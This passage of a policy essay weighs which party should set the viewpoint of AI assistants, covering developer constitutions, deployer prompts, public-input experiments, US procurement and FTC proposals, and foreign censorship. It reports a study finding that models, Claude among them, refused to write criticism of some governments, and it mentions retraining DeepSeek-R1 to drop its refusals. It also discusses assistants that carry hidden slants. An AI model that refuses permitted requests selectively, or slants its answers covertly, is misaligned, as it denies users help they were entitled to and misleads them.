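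Mor and colleagues also examine Anthropic's preference for broad standards over strict rules. In a legal system, rules give power to the people who write them, while standards give it to the people who apply them, such as judges. At an AI company, both powers stay inside the firm, but standards shift some power from the policy staff to the model. If Anthropic tells Claude to speak plainly "where the evidence is clear", Claude has to judge whether the evidence on rent caps is clear. Mor and colleagues still approve of standards, because a language model applies even a detailed rule flexibly, and a rulebook would give readers a false impression of precision.

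Some people also worry that loyalty to Anthropic could affect what Claude tells researchers who criticise the company or users who compare Claude with its rivals. The constitution's rule against giving Anthropic's interests special weight partly addresses this, but Anthropic wrote the rule, trains Claude on it and runs most of the tests of whether Claude follows it.

Abiri thinks that companies can improve how they make such decisions without showing why they should be the ones making them. He proposes that institutions the public already recognises help make the rules, that companies explain the rules in terms ordinary people understand, and that people be able to get an impartial review. Impartial review would be a real change for viewpoints. A landlord who thinks ChatGPT's default answer on rent caps is unfair can press the thumbs-down button, but nobody outside OpenAI has to consider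 whether she is right.

### Deployers: their purpose, their users

A deployer can argue as follows:

1. It knows what its product is for better than the developer does.
2. It competes for users, who will leave if its choices serve them badly.
3. A business or group that knows its purpose and can lose its users may choose its product's stance.

Deployers often do know more than developers about what their users want. A parish knows what its members want from a church assistant, and OpenAI doesn't. But a deployer can know its own purpose without sharing the user's. If an employer wants its help desk to discourage union membership, that purpose weakens its claim to advise staff on unions, however well the employer understands it. The deployer can reply that the developer's rules already protect users' basic interests, for example by forbidding harmful deception. But an answer can follow these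 rules and still serve the employer at the employee's expense.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* cites competition as the reason for giving deployers latitude, but competition does little about slants that users can't see, and employees and pupils often can't switch to another assistant. Customers rarely inspect the inside of anything they buy, as a deployer might point out. But someone who buys a bad kettle eventually finds out, while a reader who has adopted a slanted opinion may never have a reason to suspect it.

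On Lazar's account of consent, secrecy undermines authority as well as weakening the market. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 litter constables by lottery. None of them can prove their appointment, so when one orders a stranger to pick up a wrapper, the stranger seems to have no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that people can grant authority only if they can tell that they have granted it and can take it back. By this standard, a charity can't defend a hidden instruction by saying that its visitors would have agreed to it, even though that may well be true, because it never asked them.

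People who use an assistant on a parish website or a campaign's own assistant can consent to its viewpoint without reading the prompt, because they know whose views it represents. Deployers therefore have a strong claim to set the viewpoint where users can tell whose it is and can leave freely. That claim weakens as either condition fails, and an employer that hides its instructions from staff who have to use the assistant has almost no claim.

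### Users: whose opinion is it?

The user's claim begins with personal autonomy, the ability to run one's own life:

1. Adults have a right to form their own opinions.
2. An assistant that presses its maker's view on a contested question interferes with that right.
3. The user should therefore have the last word on the stance of the answers she reads.

*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* treats autonomy as the basis for a right to self-determination and a duty on others not to interfere. One could object that this duty doesn't oblige anyone to help, so a librarian who declines to write the landlord's speech hasn't violated her autonomy. The user can reply that she isn't asking for a favour. The company offers the public an adviser, and if that adviser quietly promotes its own opinion, the company hasn't provided what it offered.

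What counts as interference is harder to settle. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue that on normative questions without a ground truth, the main danger is that the model reduces users' agency by steering them to a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) compares this with traditional paternalism, such as a doctor overriding a patient's judgement for the patient's own good. He examines how AI affects three preconditions of autonomy: understanding, competence to decide, and voluntariness.

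Those preconditions also count against an assistant that always agrees. Suppose the landlord believes that rent caps always reduce supply, and the assistant knows of a city where they didn't. Mentioning that city may push her away from her view, but it improves her understanding and leaves the decision to her. An assistant that omits it to match her opinion respects her wishes but limits her understanding. Pradhan and colleagues don't recommend that models always follow the user or always press their own view. That seems right, because a user who wants practice for a debate needs something different from one who wants to know how to vote.

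Milli and colleagues propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) as a way for an assistant to inform people without steering them. The model picks a population relevant to the question and bases its answer on that population's views. This could help someone who wants to know what other people think, but the choice of population can determine the answer. For a question about rent caps, the population could be the city's tenants, its voters or everyone who might move there. If the model chooses, the developer regains much of its influence, but the answer looks like neutral reporting.

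One objection to the last step of the user's argument is that other people bear some of the effects. The landlord votes, lets out a flat and may send what the assistant writes to a thousand neighbours. Her vote doesn't give her neighbours a right to manage her opinions, since in a democracy people may vote for reasons that others find poor. Sending the messages is different, because her autonomy covers what she reads and believes but much less of what she does to other people's beliefs. OpenAI's ban on tailored political persuasion is easier to defend when she wants to target her neighbours than when she asks to be persuaded herself.

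### The public: shared rules and who writes them

The public's claim treats the leading assistants as something like infrastructure:

1. When many people use a few assistants to think about public questions, the defaults affect everyone, including people who never use them.
2. Whoever sets rules that affect everyone owes everyone a justification.
3. Public input can help to provide that justification.

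Lazar distinguishes the stakes for one person from the stakes for society. The distinction is a reply to the kind of critic who could say that a single answer about rent caps is too minor to count as infrastructure. If a slanted default changes the mind of one reader in a hundred, hardly any reader has much to complain about, but among two million readers it changes 20,000 minds, which could decide a close local vote. The infrastructure argument depends on how many people use an assistant and how much they rely on it, so it applies to ChatGPT much more than to a parish website.

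In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification where egalitarian norms of justice apply. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common views, that AI should align with human intentions and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both incomplete. The rent case supports this, since an answer that helps the charity may not help the landlord, and "helpful" doesn't specify which of them counts. They also think these views offer the wrong kind of justification, because neither addresses people who are affected by the system and hold different values. They would align AI with principles produced by a fair process.

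An alternative is to let experts supply the justification. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which chooses between actions when nobody is sure which moral theory is true:

expected choiceworthiness of an action = Σ (probability of theory i × value of the action according to theory i)

Suppose the experts give a 60% probability to a theory that puts sitting tenants first and 40% to one that puts owners first. Arguing for caps is worth +3 under the tenants' theory and −6 under the owners' theory, so it scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6. Presenting both sides is worth +1 under each, so it scores 1.0 and the rule favours it. These figures are invented, and the weakness of the rule in practice is that anyone using it would have to invent figures too. Gabriel objects that people who use such a method would still have to justify their conclusions to others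 who hold different but reasonable views about the probabilities. For example, a landlord who gives the owners' theory a 90% probability has no reason to accept the experts' 40%.

Some defenders of public input argue that the public will also make better decisions than a few experts. Condorcet's jury theorem gives this idea a precise form. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter has only a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters influence each other, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer to find. The theorem may apply to whether caps reduce supply, but it is much less clear that it applies to whether they are fair.

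Even if the public should decide, it is unclear which public. A city's residents live with its housing policy, but the same model answers questions in hundreds of cities. Gabriel sees a reason here to look for principles with support across societies, and warns that whoever governs a territory doesn't thereby acquire the right to determine how people use AI there. He suggests three routes:

- **Overlapping consensus.** People look for principles that they can all accept for their own different reasons, as many religions and philosophies accept human rights.
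- **The veil of ignorance.** They ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a tenant or a landlord would probably reject hidden slants in both directions.
- **Social choice.** They combine their actual views, by voting or in some other way.

A well-known difficulty with voting is that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three equal groups rank three defaults for political questions: balance, the expert majority view and refusal. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers the expert view, then refusal, then balance, and the third prefers refusal, then balance, then the expert view. Two-thirds then prefer balance to the expert view, two-thirds prefer the expert view to refusal, and two-thirds prefer refusal to balance. Every default loses to another, so the outcome depends on the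 order of the votes, which somebody has to set. Not every vote has this problem, but it shows why counting preferences doesn't remove the need for a fair procedure.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as equal votes, that some participants could reject, so the procedure must itself be justified before it can justify a decision. And if people adopt only principles that everyone accepts, those principles may be too general to guide an assistant. People would easily agree on "be fair", for example, but that wouldn't determine how an assistant should discuss rent caps.

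Majorities can also treat minorities badly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a model can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities, and that people could complain that a model built to resist a common prejudice doesn't represent human values. Democracies usually respond by protecting some rights from ordinary votes. Under a similar rule for assistants, the public could decide how much space each side of a tax debate gets, but not whether the assistant may demean a religious minority. That makes the public's claim more defensible, though somebody still has to decide which rights to protect.

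### Two experiments in public input

Companies have tried asking the public what rules an AI assistant should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, used an online platform where they could vote on rules and propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

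The organisers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It included a principle in favour of balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. The organisers left out statements that divided the participants, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that did the opposite. They also removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or duplicate.

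Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them similarly helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in a test covering nine areas, including disability and age. The two models gave similar answers on a survey of political opinions, perhaps because the divisive statements had dropped out or because pretraining affects a model's politics more than a list of principles does.

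The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added a principle on disability rights, taken from the experiment, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It has since replaced the whole document, and the participants had no power to keep anything they had chosen. Frazier describes the 2026 version as unilaterally authored.

OpenAI reported a similar project, called collective alignment, in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions on which people's values differ and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the *Model Spec* would recommend. The two mostly agreed, and the company turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted several, largely as clarifications, and put off a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. It declined a proposal to allow more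 political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale individualised persuasion.

That refusal is a useful test of the public's claim to decide, because many people who want more public control over AI also worry about tailored propaganda, and here a public sample was more permissive than the company. One could defend OpenAI on the grounds that the participants were judging as users, while the risk falls on the people the content would target. But OpenAI alone decided that this reason was good enough, and public input is merely advisory if it binds the company only when the company agrees with it.

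OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec, and there is no reason to doubt it. But while a survey of a good sample of 1,000 people can measure a population's opinion to within about three percentage points, it can't show that the population has authorised anyone to act on the result. For that, the participants would need a mandate from everyone else, and the company would have to accept some decisions it dislikes.

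### Can the right be divided?

Each party's claim is strong in some circumstances and weak in others, so it may be a mistake to look for one rightful decider. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input. They break a decision into finding the relevant reasons, judging how much each matters, and combining them into a verdict. They suggest that different people could handle different steps. If the question is about rent caps, economists and housing lawyers might list the likely effects, while the user decides how much each matters to her.

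Dividing the right by both question and setting might give this result:

| Decision | Who has the best claim | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to supply in cities with rent caps | People who study housing | They should report disagreement and uncertainty |
| Whether the benefits are worth the costs | The user | Her values shouldn't filter the facts she sees |
| Which side the charity's own assistant argues | The charity | Visitors can tell which side it is on and can leave |
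| How a general assistant answers without instructions | The developer, as caretaker | It publishes its reasons and accepts outside review |
| What no developer or deployer may hide from users | The public | Rights protect minorities |

In the original example, the charity may have its assistant argue for caps, as long as the landlord can tell that the assistant belongs to a campaigner. The charity may not have it deny that supply fell in a city where it did. If the landlord asks for the case against caps, the charity may leave that case out, as it could in a leaflet, but the assistant should tell her that it won't make it. If she were using ChatGPT with no deployer's instructions, she could insist on hearing the case against caps, because no campaign has a right to set the assistant's stance there.

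These answers seem reasonable, but someone has to classify the questions first. "Do rent caps hurt tenants?" sounds factual, yet the answer depends on whether "tenants" includes people still looking for a flat. Experts decide the answer if the developer classifies the question as factual, and the user decides if it is classified as a matter of values. A developer could therefore follow every row of the table and still influence the outcome by how it classifies questions.

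An assistant's setting can also change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose the city council puts the charity's assistant on the council's own housing page, with the same model, prompt and answers. Visitors now expect public information, and someone who needs a permit can't go to another council instead. The charity then loses most of its claim to choose the stance. The council can't simply take over that claim, because it is supposed to represent the landlord too.

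## Governments as a further party

A city council that puts an assistant on its housing page is a deployer, with the added duty to serve both landlords and tenants. Governments can also influence assistants that other people build and run. They do this in four roles, and an argument that justifies one role may not justify the others.

| Role | What the government does | What could justify it | Where the justification runs out |
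|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Sets conditions for the assistants it pays for | Public servants and citizens of every party have to use them | When the conditions reach the version everyone else uses |
| Consumer protector | Acts against companies that mislead people about a product | Users can't check the company's claims themselves | When officials start judging opinions instead of claims |
| Censor | Forbids or requires particular answers | A serious harm, a clear law and an independent court | When the law protects the government from criticism |
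| Source of text | Publishes laws, statistics and news that models learn from | People need to know what their government does | When nobody is free to contradict it |

Since 2025 the Trump administration has pursued its complaint about "woke AI" in the first two roles.

### The government as buyer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the order also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Contracting officers therefore have examples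 of left-wing slant to look for but none of right-wing slant.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write the two principles into their procedures for buying language models and to give staff a way to report answers that violate those principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

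According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model or its data, help for users, and a way for users to send feedback. Agencies can also ask how the vendor trained and evaluated the model, what controls it offers to organisations, and what third parties have changed. The budget office advises against demanding the model's weights.

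*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest customer. It also calls the guidance relatively limited, since it bars no particular model and mostly asks for information. Lawfare objects that vendors may evaluate themselves. This is a weakness because a vendor could report only the test of even-handedness on which its model does best.

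In 2026, agencies worked to turn the guidance into contract terms. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that a system may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft would let the government test a system, suspend it until satisfied, and charge the contractor for removing it if the contract ended over a violation.

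GSA softened much of this in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft gives contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA ends a contract for cause, and caps what they might owe for removal. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the duty to be unbiased became stricter. The June draft also divides vendors into four roles, from the developer of the model to the company that provides the finished service, with separate duties for each. Jenner & Block still thinks too much falls on the contractor, who has to answer for AI suppliers that may not know they are supporting a federal contract. For example, a firm that builds a help desk on another company's model could lose business because of a bias it didn't create and can't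 inspect.

A government's right to set conditions on the assistants it buys is the easiest of the four to defend. A tax office's assistant shouldn't favour a political party, and the government can choose one that doesn't. Even Public Knowledge and its co-signatories, who oppose the administration's wider plans, accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys for its own use.

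One model serves many customers, so changes made for the government can affect others. If a vendor meets the conditions by adding a system prompt to the government's version, other customers' answers stay the same. If it retrains the model, a landlord in Ohio who has never dealt with a federal agency gets different answers about rent caps. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, which reduces the pressure to retrain. A 2013 Supreme Court decision also suggests a limit. The Court held that Congress could not require organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of money for fighting AIDS, because the condition governed their speech outside the funded programme. By analogy, an agency could insist on a neutral assistant for its staff, but would have a weaker legal case for requiring the vendor's public assistant to match it.

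### The FTC's theory of deception

The government has no such customer's claim over assistants it doesn't buy. For those, the administration has turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On July 1, 2026, it released a nine-page proposal, published six days later as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lays out the reasoning, which comes down to five steps:

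1. AI companies tell people, openly or by implication, that their systems give the best answers the technology allows.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy, unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without disclosing it, defeats that expectation.
4. Doing so is likely to be deceptive under Section 5.
5. The company's motive makes no difference, so steering in order to obey a state law can be deceptive too.

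For the first step, the FTC quotes advertising. xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic has described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". For the second, the FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check an AI's answers any further. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces this figure to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. The figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they think the company promised. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories complain that the FTC cites no survey of what users expect, and that the quoted slogans make different promises.

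The second step also depends on the question. A user can expect accuracy about how many flats were withdrawn, but not in the same way about whether the city should cap rents. On rent caps, a user might expect even-handedness, but the FTC would then have to choose among competing definitions of it. The FTC's own main example is about facts. In it, a developer secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

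Lawyers disagree about how much a company can promise by implication. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the theory of implied promises departs from the FTC's decades-old policy on deception. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, cites an older case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. The FTC refused to treat the maker's silence alone as deceptive, because almost any omission would then count. Moriarty adds that the new theory could reach far beyond politics. If users reasonably expect an assistant to recommend products with only their interests in mind, a company that secretly favoured advertisers would also be deceiving them.

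The FTC excludes errors that come from the limits of the technology, which Sayyed calls a sensible boundary. This exclusion has an odd result for viewpoints, because the theory covers a developer that secretly instructs its model to favour rent caps but not one whose model came to favour them by accident. A developer that learned of the accidental preference and kept advertising perfect objectivity would presumably be harder to excuse.

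Deployers could fall under the theory too, since the FTC addresses companies that "market" AI systems. A property firm that marketed its assistant as an impartial housing adviser while instructing it to argue against caps would be an obvious case. The tenants' charity might not be covered, because Section 5 generally applies to businesses run for profit.

### Disclosure and the dispute over Colorado

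A company can avoid a charge of deception by telling users about its other goals. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC wants this notice to be clear and conspicuous, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the answers depart from what people would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which reproduces a short text from the FTC, adds that the notice must make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of those the user requested or would expect. Steptoe finds little guidance on what would be enough in practice. A notice could satisfy the law without removing the slant's effect, since people in experiments often followed slanted advice after seeing a warning.

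The possibility of disclosure weakens the part of the proposal aimed at the states. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the FTC to explain when its deception rules override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". He singled out Colorado, which had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination (unjustified differences in how automated systems treat groups of people). The FTC argues that fear of liability under such a law could lead a company to distort accurate answers, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

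PPC Land reports that xAI sued to block Colorado's original law on April 9, 2026, and that the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Three days later, a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. In May, before the FTC released its proposal, Colorado replaced the law with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Moriarty says the replacement ties the test for bias to existing civil rights laws. The FTC maintains in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

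Moriarty and Sayyed both point out that disclosure undermines the claim that federal law and Colorado's law conflict. If a company can satisfy the FTC by telling users that it has adjusted its system to comply with Colorado's law, it can obey both. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories add that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception, and that a policy statement can't override state law anyway. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the underlying assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. A lender's model that wrongly marks reliable borrowers from one group as risky would become more accurate if the lender corrected it.

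Colorado's law is also an odd test case for government influence on an assistant's viewpoint, because it mainly concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a flat, a job or a loan. An assistant that answers a landlord's question about rent caps is not making such a decision.

The FTC had not finalized the proposal by the end of August 2026, a month after the comment deadline, and doesn't appear to have done so since. Even a final version would only state how the agency interprets existing law. A company would face a binding decision only if the FTC brought a case against it and won.

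### Who judges the truth

The broadest objection is that the proposal would make a government agency the judge of what is true. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories compare it to an agency declaring that newspapers have promised to report the truth, then ordering any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They add that a future Commission with different politics could use the same power over what models write about climate science or vaccines. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the agency to return to its ordinary work of protecting consumers.

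This objection also comes from outside the administration's usual opponents. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws and wants Congress to set national rules. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, also wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

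Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as letting the FTC act on what a company claims about its model but not on what the model writes. On this reading, a company could build an openly progressive or conservative chatbot as long as it didn't advertise it as something else. This is close to ordinary consumer protection, and it fits the distinction between a campaign's own assistant and an adviser falsely presented as neutral.

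The FTC might be able to bring a case over an assistant's answers on rent caps without deciding what is true about them. If investigators found an instruction to argue against caps and an advertisement promising impartial answers, they could compare the two documents. But the agency would still choose whom to investigate, and its examples of distortion involve "equity" and "historical injustices", with none from the other side, so a rule that is neutral on paper can still put pressure on only one kind of viewpoint.

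The agency's announcement (FTC, 2026) gives some support to this suspicion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers about the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and tied the final policy to the president's goals for American AI. The vote was 2–0, and Moriarty notes that the Commission no longer has members from the opposing party to criticise the decision or vouch for it.

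### Is a developer's viewpoint protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's control over private speech, so the government's power to regulate how a model answers depends largely on whether the developer is speaking when it chooses how the model answers. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. A majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" the result.

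Public Knowledge and its co-signatories apply this to assistants. They argue that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects a model's training data, decides which responses the model is trained to prefer, and sets its instructions. They also argue that users have their own right to receive the answers. In their view, selling the assistant as a product doesn't change this, since books and video games are products too.

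*Moody* leaves more doubt than this suggests. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without settling them, and Justice Alito called its discussion of platforms' speech nonbinding. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett asked whether a platform still expresses anything if its owners leave decisions about content to an AI tool.

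These doubts matter more for some answers than others. OpenAI's written rule that its models should call slavery wrong looks much like a newspaper's editorial policy. An answer that agrees with the landlord because the model guesses she dislikes caps looks more like the feeds that the Court set aside. It is even harder to call an accidental lean anyone's expression. The constitutional claim may therefore be strongest when a developer slants answers on purpose. That claim would protect the developer from the government, but the developer would still lack a good answer to a user who feels misled.

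Early rulings on chatbots have not settled the matter. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the question. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because the person who read the false statement had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe it. This reasoning fits badly with the FTC's assumption that users expect accuracy, though the FTC could reply that users warned about mistakes have not been told about deliberate steering.

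Companies have no right to make false claims in advertising, whatever legal protection their assistants' answers have. It is less clear what the government may force them to disclose. Courts usually allow rules that require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories think a duty to publish the system prompt might pass that test, because the text already exists, but a duty to admit to an ideology would not. They cite a 2026 survey in which 89% of participants wanted some transparency about system prompts. In one experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect. Requiring companies to publish prompts may therefore be more useful as well as easier to defend in court, at least for slants that come from the prompt.

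### Manipulation and transparency in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates how an assistant influences people rather than the opinions it expresses. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to favour rent caps could count as deceptive, but the landlord would struggle to show significant harm from one slanted answer.

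The Act's rule on chatbot notices doesn't require companies to tell people whose side an assistant takes. Systems intended to influence how people vote count as high-risk and will face stricter duties. Because this category depends on what a system is for, it would probably include a party's persuasion bot but not a general assistant that somebody asks about an election.

### Governments as censors

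China regulates what AI services may say. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A technical standard from 2024 sets out how to test for this. Each company should keep at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The company should keep another 500 that the model ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so one that avoided politics altogether would fail.

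Outside tests suggest that such rules have a large effect. In January 2025, the software company Promptfoo tested the model DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 prompts on topics sensitive in China, and it refused about 85% of them. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Promptfoo chose its topics to provoke refusals, and the American agency works for a rival government, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The restriction can also be removed. Anyone could download R1's weights, and the American company Perplexity soon retrained a version to answer the forbidden questions.

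Models can also reflect restrictions on speech that their home countries don't impose. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Associated Press covered in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026). The Board wrote seven requests for political criticism, such as a pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest. It sent them in English as a user in Australia and changed which government they were about.

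Overall, the models were much more likely to help criticize authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A general reluctance to insult monarchs can't explain the difference between the two kings, because Claude would then have declined in both cases. An Australian who wanted to protest in Brisbane against events in China could get less help than one protesting against events in Chile.

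The Board couldn't determine the cause of these selective refusals. It suggested that the models may have absorbed a bias from their training data, or that companies may have weighed their legal risks. If a company is applying Thailand's laws to an Australian out of caution, it can stop, but if the bias comes from the data, the company first has to find it. Researchers could look for the cause by comparing an open model before and after behavioural training. If the pretrained model readily continues a limerick about the Thai king and the trained model refuses, that would suggest the later training is the cause.

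Democracies also censor speech. Germany, for example, prohibits Holocaust denial, and an assistant that serves German users has to respect that. This kind of law targets a particular harm, and an independent court can review how officials apply it. A ban on criticising a ruler is much harder to justify, because criticism is one way people hold that ruler to account. Applying Thailand's ban to a user in Australia is even harder to justify, because that user has no vote in Thailand and never agreed to its laws.

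### Governments as authors

Governments also write a great deal of the text that models learn from, including laws, court rulings, statistics and press releases. Much of it is valuable. A housing ministry's website is probably the best source on what a rent law requires, but the ministry, like the landlords' lobby, is an interested party on whether the law works.

Unlike a lobby, a government can silence the people who disagree. State-controlled media have already made some models' answers about China's leaders more favourable. ABC News gives an example from a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

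An assistant needs official sources to explain a government's position, so removing all text from governments that control the press would be a poor remedy. Developers could instead look for independent writing in the same language, including work by exiles and foreign reporters, and check whether the model's answers change with the language of the question. Outsiders can check some of this too, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that names the most heavily used websites.
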